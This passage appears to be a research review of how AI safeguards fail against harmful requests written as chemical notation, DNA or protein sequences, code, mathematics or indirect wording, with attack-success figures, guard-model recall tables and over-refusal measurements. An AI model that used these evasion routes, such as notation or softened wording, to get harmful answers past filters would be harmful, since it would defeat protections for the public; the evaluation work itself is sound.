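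All ten models date from 2025, and the newest models in the other three studies date from no later than the end of that year, so these results probably understate what current frontier models can do. On questions that involve generating a structure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 11%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 20%. This single improvement doesn't establish a rate of progress, but it gives no reason to treat the 2025 scores as an upper limit.

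### What better reading is worth to an attacker

A harmful request in chemical notation helps an attacker only if three things happen. No safeguard blocks it, the model identifies the right molecule, and the answer is correct. The chance that all three happen is

P(not blocked) × P(molecule read correctly) × P(answer correct),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose a safeguard lets through 2% of harmful requests in plain English and 50% of the same requests in notation, and that 40% of the answers are correct once the model knows which substance the user means. All of these numbers are invented. The result then depends on how well the model reads:

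| Request | Not blocked | Read correctly | Answer correct | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 2% | 100% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Notation, weak reader | 50% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Notation, better reader | 50% | 60% | 40% | 12% |

An attacker gains almost nothing by using notation with the older model, which reads it poorly, even though the safeguard misses half of the requests. The same safeguard is twelve times as risky with the model that reads notation better. A developer who tested it only with the older model would have seen little cause for concern.

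If the chance of a correct answer is the same in both forms, notation pays off for the attacker once

P(molecule read correctly) > P(plain request not blocked) / P(notation request not blocked).

In the example, the threshold is 2% / 50%, or 4%. The better a safeguard works on prose compared with notation, the less skill a model needs at reading notation for notation to be the better route. By this measure, even a success rate of 30–40% on simple molecules is enough to matter.

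The factors can also affect each other. Identifying a dangerous substance may lead a model to refuse, and may give an activation probe a signal to detect. If better reading cut the share of unblocked notation requests from 50% to 10%, the better reader in the table would help the attacker 2.4% of the time instead of 12%. Separate filters don't benefit from the model's improvement, so better reading is most dangerous where protection depends mainly on a small classifier in front of the model.

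The four studies provide evidence only about the second and third factors. Measuring the first requires safety tests with chemical notation, which researchers had begun to run by 2024. The third depends heavily on the question. Reasoning models answered about 90% of the simple property questions in *ChemInsight*, but o3-mini at its high setting predicted the product of only 56% of ChemIQ's textbook reactions from canonical strings. A model that misreads a molecule can also give a fluent, detailed answer about something else. A judge looking for harmful content may count that answer as a successful attack, even though it would be useless to the person who asked.

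### What random drug-like molecules leave unmeasured

Drawing molecules at random from a database makes for a better reading test, because a model can't easily answer from memory. But many of the substances that worry safety teams are well known and appear in reference works, often with their notation next to their name. A model may recognize such a string as a whole, as it probably does with CCO, without working through the graph. ChemIQ's scores could therefore understate how well models identify famous compounds. They could also overstate how well models read other substances, because ChemIQ leaves out charged molecules, rare ring systems and handedness, and handedness can change what a substance does in the body.

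The benchmarks also score exact answers, which may be a higher or lower standard than a user needs. A model that recognizes the main chemical groups in a molecule might correctly describe the molecule's general behavior without being able to name it. Someone trying to make a substance would need a series of correct, practical steps, and one wrong step could ruin the result. Scores on naming and textbook reactions don't measure how often a model would get every step right.

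Software is probably the largest omission from these tests. Runcie and colleagues turned off the models' tools on purpose, to find out what the models could do alone. But developers have built systems in which a language model passes structures to chemistry programs that parse SMILES by fixed rules. OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names to structures, converted 98% of the names in *SpecMol* correctly, compared with 28% for GPT-5 on its own. A model with such tools could identify nearly any molecule the software can handle, so tests of unaided reading understate what the whole system can read.

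## DNA and protein sequences as input that text filters cannot judge

Chemistry software can work out a molecule's structure from a SMILES string by fixed rules. No such rules exist for working out what a protein does in an organism from its sequence, so a text filter has no simple way to judge a protein sequence. The newest general language models can interpret some sequences, but the filters and safety tests around them mostly can't, and this gap matters more as a result of the models' ability.

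### What the letters stand for

A gene can be thousands of DNA letters long. Cells read the letters in groups of three, and most groups stand for one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. The chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

The English word MEAL is also a valid, though very short, protein sequence, in which the letters stand for methionine, glutamate, alanine and leucine. A gene could encode it as ATGGAAGCTCTG or in 47 other ways, because most amino acids have more than one three-letter DNA code.

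Long, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *GenomeQA* that DNA differs from the text a classifier learns from because it has no words or grammar that a person could read, related signals can lie far apart, and the meaning of a stretch depends on its context. Proteins are no easier to judge, since harmless and harmful ones use the same 20 letters. Changing one letter can switch an enzyme off, while two proteins with very different sequences may do the same job. A classifier trained on prose must therefore rely on the words around the sequence, and it has almost nothing to score if those words are only "What does this protein do?"

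### Comparing a sequence with known ones

Biologists usually identify a sequence by looking it up. A program such as BLAST compares it with a reference database, such as GenBank for DNA, and lists the closest entries. If the database held MEALTIDE and a user submitted MEALTIME, the program would find that seven of the eight letters match, an identity of 87.5%. Real programs also allow for inserted or missing letters and estimate how likely a match that good is to arise by chance. With only eight letters, a chance match would be very likely.

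When a database search finds a match, a person can check the matching record, whereas a classifier gives a score without reasons. But Hou, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *PhageBench* that such searches, though accurate for known sequences, fail for those that resemble nothing on record.

A match also does not show whether a sequence is dangerous. A harmless protein can belong to the same family as a harmful one, and someone who submits a toxin's sequence may be working on an antidote. The records themselves can be wrong. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, checked three proteins that the curated database Swiss-Prot names as inactive enzymes and found that published experiments contradicted two of the names.

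### How well general models read sequences

Some models learn from biological data instead of text. Protein language models work much like a chatbot's underlying model but analyze amino acids instead of words, as MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* explains. Evo 2, a similar model for DNA, learned from about nine trillion DNA letters, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Good results from such models are weak evidence of what a general chatbot can do, and training a chatbot to do both can reduce its general accuracy. When Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, trained a general model to output protein structures, its accuracy on 350 general questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

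Long and colleagues gave six general models from 2025 raw DNA of up to 1,000 letters. Hou and colleagues gave eight models the genomes of phages, viruses that infect bacteria, in pieces of up to 50,000 letters. The best model averaged 61% on the four-option questions in *GenomeQA*, where guessing gives 25%, and 56% in *PhageBench*, where guessing gives 40%. Single tasks varied much more:

| Task | Best general model | Guessing |
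|---|---|---|
| *GenomeQA*: pick the short DNA pattern that a named protein binds | 92% | 25% |
| *GenomeQA*: pick the sequence from a given broad group of organisms | 77% | 25% |
| *GenomeQA*: pick the sequence with a site where cells cut and rejoin a gene's copy | 33% | 25% |
| *PhageBench*: name the bacteria that a phage infects | 63% | 25% |
| *PhageBench*: tell a phage from other DNA | 71% | 50% |
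| *PhageBench*: tell whether a phage can settle in its host's genome | 57% | 50% |

The models did best where a short pattern or the overall mix of letters was enough to answer the question, and worst where they had to find one small feature in a long string. Long and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from the best model. In 13% of them, the model cited a stretch of DNA that wasn't in the sequence, and in 8% it analyzed a randomly shuffled sequence as if it were real.

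Memorization could inflate scores on well-known proteins, so *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used only proteins that became public after the start of 2025. Leading commercial models beat small protein-specific chat models by more than 20 percentage points. But the small models often failed to give a valid answer, so this is weak evidence that general models interpret proteins better than specialist software does. *Trion-1* (2026) reports scores between 43% and 62% for six general models on another set of protein questions, with Claude Opus 4.7 well ahead of the rest.

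Mungall and Joachimiak's tests from November 2026 are the newest and suggest a large improvement. The researchers took 20 active enzymes of one type and changed a single amino acid that each needs to work. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon called all 20 originals active and none of the altered versions. A model that rejected any altered sequence would get the same result, so the researchers also made the same kinds of change at positions with no known role. The two Claude models called all 58 of these decoys active, but they called active only 3 and 8 of the 58 versions with a change that should matter.

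The three models also named a correct protein family for 39, 35 and 20 of 45 proteins, and between them they assigned a family to only one shuffled sequence. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, named a correct family for 7 of the 45 and assigned families to 28 of 60 shuffled sequences. The three newer models found it harder to state a protein's function. They were right about 5, 4 and 2 of 12 proteins that did not resemble any protein with an earlier published structure, and they stated wrong answers as confidently as correct ones.

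These tests are small, and Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run specialist tools for comparison. They describe a separate benchmark, PG-LLM, in which the best general model ranked protein variants better than most specialist predictors that use sequence alone, but not as well as the leading one. For safeguards, the trend in models' ability matters more than its exact level, because as a model improves, the gap widens between what it can interpret and what a filter trained on prose can judge.

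### Safety tests that cannot read the answer

Safety tests have the same problem when a model's answer contains a sequence. A judge that reads prose can detect that the model complied but can't distinguish a sequence for a protein that might work from gibberish.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *SciSafeEval*, extended safety testing beyond text to molecular, protein and genomic formats, which earlier benchmarks had largely overlooked. But *SciSafeEval* did not solve the problem of judging the answers, because it uses no software to predict a protein's structure or toxicity, as Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*.

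Quan and colleagues added that software in a test of 32 models on 631 requests for harmful proteins. They counted an answer only if the model complied, the sequence resembled a natural protein, and a predictor classed it as toxic. The share of answers that met all three conditions ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Five language models then judged answers as text, and the best caught only 17.5% of the sequences the software had flagged.

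Across the 32 models, refusal rates also had almost no correlation with the share of answers that were flagged (−0.05). One model refused 42% of the requests and another refused none, yet about 24% of each model's answers were flagged. Nine models that refused few or some of the requests had fewer than 5% of their answers flagged because they could rarely write a plausible protein.

All of these figures come from computer predictions. Quan and colleagues made no proteins, and a flagged sequence might not fold, might be impossible to produce, or might do nothing. The 50.7% is not a rate of working toxins, and the software may have wrongly flagged some of the sequences that the text judges appeared to miss. But the finding that refusals and flagged content diverge doesn't require the software to be right about every sequence.

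### What stricter filtering costs biologists

Quan and colleagues also tested guard models on the requests, which described proteins in ordinary English, so the results do not show how the guards would handle a pasted sequence. Llama Guard 3 blocked about 84% of the harmful requests and 11.3% of 300 harmless ones about proteins. Google's ShieldGemma blocked about 25% of the harmful requests and 9.3% of the harmless ones. BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that the researchers trained on 600 protein requests, blocked 98.9% of the harmful requests and 1.0% of the harmless ones.

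Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 protein requests are harmful, an invented figure. The guards would then flag:

| Guard | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | about 11,300 | 0.07% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 or 3 | about 9,300 | 0.03% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

Even the best of these would wrongly stop about 1,000 requests from biologists for every 10 harmful ones it caught. Its 1.0% false-positive rate is based on only 3 of 300 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3%. Its recall fell to 92% on reworded requests.

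Telling the model itself to be careful can make it refuse more harmless requests. A general safety instruction raised one model's refusals of the harmless protein requests from 0.4% to 18.2%. *SafeSci*, a 2026 benchmark, also found excessive refusals to varying degrees among 24 models. It argues that the safety of a scientific question depends on its context, which would rule out a fixed list of forbidden topics.

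Blocking every prompt that contains a sequence would be even worse, since nearly everyone who submits one is doing ordinary biology. A filter that reacts to how the letters look can also block harmless prompts. In Mungall and Joachimiak's tests, Google's service blocked one of 272 prompts on safety grounds, and that prompt contained a shuffled sequence with no biological meaning. The cause of the block is unknown.

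### Screening the sequence itself

A more promising approach is to have the text classifier assess the words and a specialist tool assess the sequence. Long runs of A, C, G and T rarely occur in prose, so simple software can detect much of this input and send it to the specialist tool. That tool compares the sequence with known hazards and may also predict its function. It can then return a short text description, a form of normalization, so that the classifier can assess the sequence and the request together. An output classifier would need the same help with sequences that the model writes.

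This lets most biologists continue their conversations, because a sequence from yeast or a houseplant would match no hazard. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Quan and colleagues consider a full biological assessment of each answer too computationally demanding to run live. A lookup against a limited list of known hazards should need much less computing, but it would miss any hazard not on the list.

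Researchers who work on dangerous organisms would still trigger the screener constantly. Managed access can help them by letting a developer verify a user's identity and institution, then allow work that it would refuse to an anonymous user. Verification takes time, though, and is probably hardest for students and small laboratories. It also does little against insiders, who already have valid credentials, as Chan and colleagues note. Managed access covers only models that a developer controls. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

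Screening at DNA synthesis comes later and doesn't depend on which model someone used. A sequence can't infect or poison anyone until it is made into a physical molecule, which usually requires ordering it from a company that makes DNA. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point. The supplier receives the sequence itself, so it can screen the order regardless of how the customer worded a prompt or whether a chatbot's filter interpreted it correctly.

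The studies that Chan and colleagues review support placing a safeguard there. In a randomized trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. But on biosecurity-related computer tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI seems to help more with designs than with physical work, though some researchers argue that such trials understate the risk.

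Synthesis screening also has gaps. It has relied largely on similarity to known hazardous sequences, so it can miss hazards that don't resemble anything in the database, and Chan and colleagues expect AI-assisted design to make screening harder. Benchtop machines also let some laboratories make DNA without placing an order. Screening can't stop harmful advice that requires no new DNA, so the filters around the model have to catch it. For ordinary biologists, however, a false alarm in synthesis screening may be less disruptive than one in a chat window, because the supplier knows who the customer is and can ask what the order is for, while a chatbot's filter usually just refuses.

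## What attack-success experiments on code, mathematics and chemistry measured

A benchmark such as ChemIQ tests whether a model can read a technical format. In an attack-success experiment, researchers write harmful requests in such a format, send them to a model and count the harmful answers.

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 520 harmful requests as code to complete. The average success rate rose from 51% to 78% as the inputs became less like prose. In *SMILES-Prompting*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of asking two models about 30 prohibited substances. Chemical notation was among the most successful, and when it failed, the model had often misread the molecule. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*. The success rate was 46% for harmful requests reworked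 as real mathematics problems, 11% for requests that only had mathematical notation added, and 10% for plain requests.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. In the code study, the attack-success rate rose from 12% to 81% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but it fell for three of the eight models, in one case from 94% to 84%. Ren and colleagues noticed that smaller models often misunderstood the task when the input was least like prose. This fits the earlier finding that a format becomes a problem only once a model can read it.

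The mathematics averages cover different sets of models because the researchers tested surface notation on only four of the eight. On those four, the averages were 56% for reworked requests, 11% for surface notation and 8% for plain requests, so the contrast is larger than in the headline figures. Surface notation left most of the original wording visible, which may be why it made so little difference. But the reworked requests also differed in length, complexity and formatting, and Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole gap to the reworking.

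### Mostly tests of refusal

Nearly all of these figures measure whether a model refused. None of the three studies tested whether a separate guard model would flag the prompts, so a success rate of 46% doesn't mean that 46% of the requests would get past one.

Attack success rates for commercial models are harder to interpret because a provider may run its own filters. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita report that OpenAI's service blocked some requests about biology and weapons before they reached GPT-5. The success rate for GPT-5 therefore reflects both the model and the filter, and they don't report how many requests the filter blocked. They ran two open models on their own machines to avoid this problem.

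Ren and colleagues ran one small test of a separate filter, passing five models' answers to 50 requests through OpenAI's moderation tool. Without the tool, attacks succeeded 84–86% of the time. The tool lowered each model's rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four of the 50 requests. Because the tool checked the models' answers, the test doesn't show whether a filter would recognize the harmful prompts.

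### How the judge changes the result

The simplest automated judge looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this method with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. They sent 50 harmful requests to three small open models in languages with little training text. The measured success rate was 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with the language model.

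The researchers looked at 50 of the answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Attacks that use code or mathematics can be misjudged in a similar way, because a model can finish a program or solve an equation without supplying anything harmful. Ren and colleagues saw some models replace a harmful task with a harmless one, such as listing healthy eating habits. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted that list as a successful attack.

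Like a safety classifier, a judge has a recall and a false-positive rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these affect the average result:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate on the first system, but 76% recall and a 16% false-positive rate on the second. Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to compare two models or two formats.

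The same formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Suppose the judge in the mathematics study had 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, figures invented here because the researchers had no human check of its verdicts. The measured 46% for reworked requests would then mean a true rate of 45%, while the 11% for surface notation would mean only about 1%. If the judge instead wrongly accepted 30% of the harmless answers to reworked requests, perhaps because long worked solutions looked like compliance, the true rate for those requests would be about 27%. Reworking would still matter, but much less than the measured rates suggest.

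*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of the two test sets contained 330 answers that were not refusals, some of them from code-based attacks. Humans counted 73 of these, or 22%, as successful. The best judge wrongly counted 3.9% of the other 257 as successful. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public collection of test requests, had an accuracy of 85.5%. Its other scores imply that it counted about 85 answers as successful, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. Its total was close to the human count mainly because these errors partly canceled out, which might not happen with another format.

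The three studies checked their judges to different degrees. Wong and colleagues manually reviewed their automated judge's verdicts and corrected mistakes. Ren and colleagues reported 95% agreement between their judge and a majority of human raters, which is good evidence for the overall result, but the judge could still make more errors on some inputs than on others. The mathematics study relied entirely on a small model, GPT-5-Nano, which followed the instructions from HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests.

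A later paper gives another reason for caution about the mathematics results. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their own yes-or-no judge labelled 61–70% of answers to plain, harmless prompts as successful attacks. On harmful prompts, its success rate almost exactly matched the share of requests that the model hadn't refused. They concluded that no attack success number from the paper, or from their earlier measurements, was fit to report. All three researchers behind the mathematics study also co-wrote this paper, but it doesn't specify whether those earlier measurements include that study. If they do, the 46% is best read as the share of requests that the models didn't refuse.

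### What counts as one success

A rate also depends on how many chances an attacker gets. If each answer to a request has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. A study that counts the best of 90 answers can therefore report a high success rate for an attack that almost always fails on any single try.

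Repetition can also make plain requests succeed. Nguyen and colleagues recorded no successes when they asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 plain harmful requests once. When they collected 100 answers to each, their stricter judge rated at least one answer a success for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the share at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model a different set of plain requests 50 times each and measured 83%. An earlier comparison had reported 88% for the best specialized attack on this model, although with a different judge. If researchers give an attack many tries and the plain request only one, they can mistake the effect of repetition for the effect of the attack.

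The code and mathematics studies scored one answer per request in each form, so repeated tries don't explain their results. *CodeAttack* reports that its method succeeded more than 80% of the time on all eight models, but this is true only if the best of three input versions is chosen separately for each model. The version with the highest average, 78%, succeeded only 54% of the time on the smallest Llama model. Choosing the best version for each model is a reasonable way to estimate what an informed attacker could achieve, but it doesn't measure how well any single version works across models.

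Attack success rates also depend on which requests are tested. GPT-5's rates for the three kinds of reworked mathematics problem ranged from 13% to 32% on HarmBench and from 25% to 52% on JailbreakBench. The model, judge and reworking methods were the same, so the difference comes mainly from the requests, though chance may account for some of it because JailbreakBench has only 100 requests.

Some requests labelled harmful are also not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a public set of 160 requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how the subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests in its category for political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Models answered 31–52% of the full set in plain English, but this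 is weak evidence about their safety if many of the requests deserved an answer.

The mathematics study used other collections of harmful requests, which range from malware to disinformation. One example in the paper is a request for a persuasive article that blames South Korea alone for starting the Korean War. An answer to that request counts as much toward the average success rate as an answer about a weapon. The study doesn't report rates by type of harm, so its average doesn't show how often the most dangerous requests succeeded.

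### Compliance and useful help

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong answer. Researchers can seldom check such answers directly, because testing dangerous instructions would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then applied eight jailbreaks. The models answered, but their accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

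This loss appears to be much smaller in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the jailbreaks when given the most time to reason. The test covers one family of models, and results on harmless questions may not carry over exactly to harmful ones. Still, without testing a particular model with a particular attack, a developer can't safely assume that the jailbroken model will give bad advice.

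Wong and colleagues counted a chemistry attack as successful only if the answer was correct for the requested substance. When requests used chemical notation, both GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B cooperated, and the recorded failures occurred because the models misidentified compounds. In most of these failures, the models still gave sensitive information, but about a different substance. The success rate therefore made the models' refusals look more effective than they were.

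Neither the code study nor the mathematics study measured whether an answer would work in practice, so their success rates are better evidence that models failed to refuse than that attackers gained anything useful. Technical instructions have to be correct to be useful, but a harmful answer that needs no special accuracy, such as an abusive message, may cause harm as soon as the model writes it.

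### Whether newer models are safer

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita describe GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini as substantially more robust than older models. Their results support an improvement from older to newer models for OpenAI but not for Google. The ranges below cover the three kinds of reworked problem.

| Model | Plain requests, HarmBench | Reworked, HarmBench | Reworked, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
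| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 50.3–60.4% | 53–70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9% | 14.5–31.4% | 25–57% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 13.2–32.1% | 25–52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 49.7–65.4% | 63–78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 58.5–67.3% | 61–70% |

The average attack success rate for reworked problems fell by more than half on HarmBench and by about a third on JailbreakBench from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. It showed no clear change between the two Gemini models, rising from 59% to 62% on HarmBench and falling from 70% to 67% on JailbreakBench. A model's release date therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle such requests, and the developer's choices about training and filtering probably matter more.

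A low attack-success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safety. Vicuna 13B, an older open model without explicit safety training, had the highest rate of the eight models on plain HarmBench requests, at 22%. On reworked problems its rates were 21–45%, lower than those of several models with safety training. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita think it was too weak at mathematics to follow many of the problems. Attacks could succeed much more often on a more capable successor with the same lack of safety training.

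The newest Anthropic model in the mathematics study is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. The improvement in GPT-5 gives some reason to expect further progress at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about other developers' models. The results for Gemini 3 Flash show that newer models don't necessarily improve.

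### The missing harmless control

Even where a model refuses most harmful requests in a technical format, it may not have recognized the harm. It may simply refuse that format. To tell the difference, researchers need to send harmless requests in the same form and compute the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests in the same format.

Suppose two models each refuse 95% of harmful requests written as equations. The first also refuses 93% of harmless ones, such as the earlier puzzle about apples and pears, so its harm gap is only 2 percentage points. It rejects nearly all equations, whether or not they are harmful. The second refuses only 5% of the harmless ones, so its gap is 90 points. A test with only harmful requests would score both models at 95%.

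Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured how often four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters refused 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They presented the requests first in plain English and then in a form that disguised the individual characters. Each table cell gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, the rate for harmless requests, and the gap in percentage points.

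| Model | Plain English | Disguised characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92%, 10%, gap 82 | 99%, 99%, gap 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92%, 11%, gap 81 | 91%, 30%, gap 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95%, 16%, gap 79 | 93%, 48%, gap 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38%, 1%, gap 37 | 91%, 63%, gap 28 |

Judged only on disguised harmful requests, the four models look nearly the same, and Llama looks slightly safer than Qwen. But Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, while Qwen answered most of the harmless ones. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in disguise than in plain English, but the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was smaller in disguise.

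Part of the effect came from the text introducing the disguised request. When the researchers put the same introduction before unaltered harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 10% to 83%, but Qwen's barely changed. Llama was therefore reacting largely to the announcement of an unusual format, while the altered characters accounted for nearly all of Qwen's loss.

The size of the gap also depends on the encoding. With a second encoding, which altered the characters differently, Llama's gap was 18 points and Qwen's was 77. Mistral couldn't read this encoding and refused every request, harmful or harmless. Experiments also need to check that the model understands the input, because a gap of zero might only mean that it doesn't. These results come from small models and altered text, so they don't show how large the gap would be for code, mathematics or chemistry.

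Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one that also transformed harmless requests and reported how often models rejected them. That rate reached 40% for one model. The code and mathematics studies were among the ten without this control, and Wong and colleagues tested only prohibited substances.

Testing harmless requests as a control would add little information where attack success rates are highest. If 78% of harmful requests got harmful answers, the model refused at most 22%, so its harm gap (how much more often it refuses harmful requests than harmless ones) can't exceed 22 points. The control matters most when success rates are low, as GPT-5's was. GPT-5 may have recognized the harm in many of the reworked problems, or it may have become more likely to refuse any mathematics problem that resembled them. The published figures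 fit both explanations. The first would be good for users, but the second could stop students and researchers from getting help.

Without disguised harmless requests as a control, an experiment can also miss progress. Zhang, Xu and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through three stages of post-training. Between the first stage and the last, its refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. Its refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap, the difference between the two rates, grew from 20 to 46 points. The model had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a developer who tracked only the harmful requests would have seen no improvement and perhaps a slight decline.

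## Experiments that change the wording and keep the request

Researchers can study disguise more cleanly by keeping a request the same and changing only its wording. Experiments of this kind mostly use ordinary prose and change less at a time than the attack experiments on code, mathematics and chemistry did. In the most thorough one, researchers also ran every version through safety classifiers.

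### Jargon and academic register

*InfoFlood* (Yadav, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared linguistically dense rewordings of harmful requests with five earlier attacks on four models, and the dense versions usually succeeded more often. Two moderation filters then lowered the success rate by only 0 to 4 percentage points. However, the paper doesn't report how often the same filters flagged the plain requests. One of the filters scores text for qualities such as toxicity and threats, so it may have missed many plain requests too. The study therefore shows that the filters rarely caught dense requests, but not that dense wording lowered detection.

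Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025), in *Behind the Mask*, gave three small open models 400 harmful requests posed as engineering problems and 100 harmless ones, and reported full compliance with 94% of the harmful ones. The compliance figures are identical for all three models, which come from different developers, an unlikely coincidence that casts doubt on the 94%. The benchmark has no plain versions of the harmful requests, and the test included no guard model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful requests are often highly technical while the harmless ones are simpler. Some of the harmful requests describe goals that many engineers share, such as cleaning up a pollutant, and count as harmful because of what a careless design might do.

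*SORRY-Bench* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of jargon because it rewords the same harmful requests in 20 ways. Using technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 percentage points in every model it tested this way, but phrasing the requests as questions lowered compliance slightly in six of eight models. These models are more than two years old, and the figures cover only the models' own refusals.

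A professional setting can make a model more cautious. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added an introduction about a supreme court to prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of German prompts about violence rose from 13% to 54%, while Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the introduction. The effect of a register probably depends on the model and on the words that come with that register.

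*ExpGuard* (2026) claims that technical jargon lets harmful content past general-purpose guard models, and it offers a test set for finance, healthcare and law. Low recall on such a set could come from the jargon or from the subject. A guard that misses a subtle kind of financial fraud in specialist language might also miss it in everyday words, so each request needs a plain version to separate the two effects.

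### The same request at three levels of explicitness

Explicitness is how plainly a request states its aim, whatever the aim is. Someone who wants to cancel a gym membership might ask "How do I cancel my gym membership?", which is explicit, or "What do people do when they've stopped going to the gym?", which is less so.

Karne started with 714 harmful requests from three public collections and produced three versions of each: indirect, direct and blunt. The original served as whichever version it fitted best, and a language model wrote the other two. The same model and a second one then checked that all versions asked for the same thing and differed clearly in explicitness. Exclusions removed 67 requests, leaving 647. Of those removed, 29 were excluded because the first model refused to rewrite them, and most of these were about biology. The results therefore provide little evidence about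 the requests that most worry biosecurity teams.

Two people independently checked 100 of the sets. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. This suggests that the indirect versions differ fairly reliably from the other two, but the difference between the direct and blunt versions is doubtful.

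The main model in the study was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. It wrote eight answers to each version of a request, and Karne counted the request as answered if at least one of them complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 27, 114 and 482 for the same three wordings. Gemma's count rose 28-fold between the two extremes, blunt and indirect. It answered 60 requests in their original wording, so indirect wording raised that count less than sixfold, which is still a large increase.

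Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and for most of these the softer wording got the asker much the same thing. Karne had the answers graded against the original wording, because an indirect request could be a milder one that the model is right to answer. For 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two human annotators, who each looked at about 200 of the answers, rated nearly all of them harmful.

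### What the safety classifiers caught

A classifier adds nothing when it flags a request the model would have refused anyway. Karne therefore computed recall separately for requests that Gemma refused and requests it answered. He tested four guard models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. He also tested two activation probes and Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from a model's internal harm signal. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

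The first three columns of figures give the share of all 647 requests that each classifier flagged. The next two give recall on indirect requests, and the last counts how many of the 344 softened requests got past the classifier and received an answer.

| Classifier | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Missed of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
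| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
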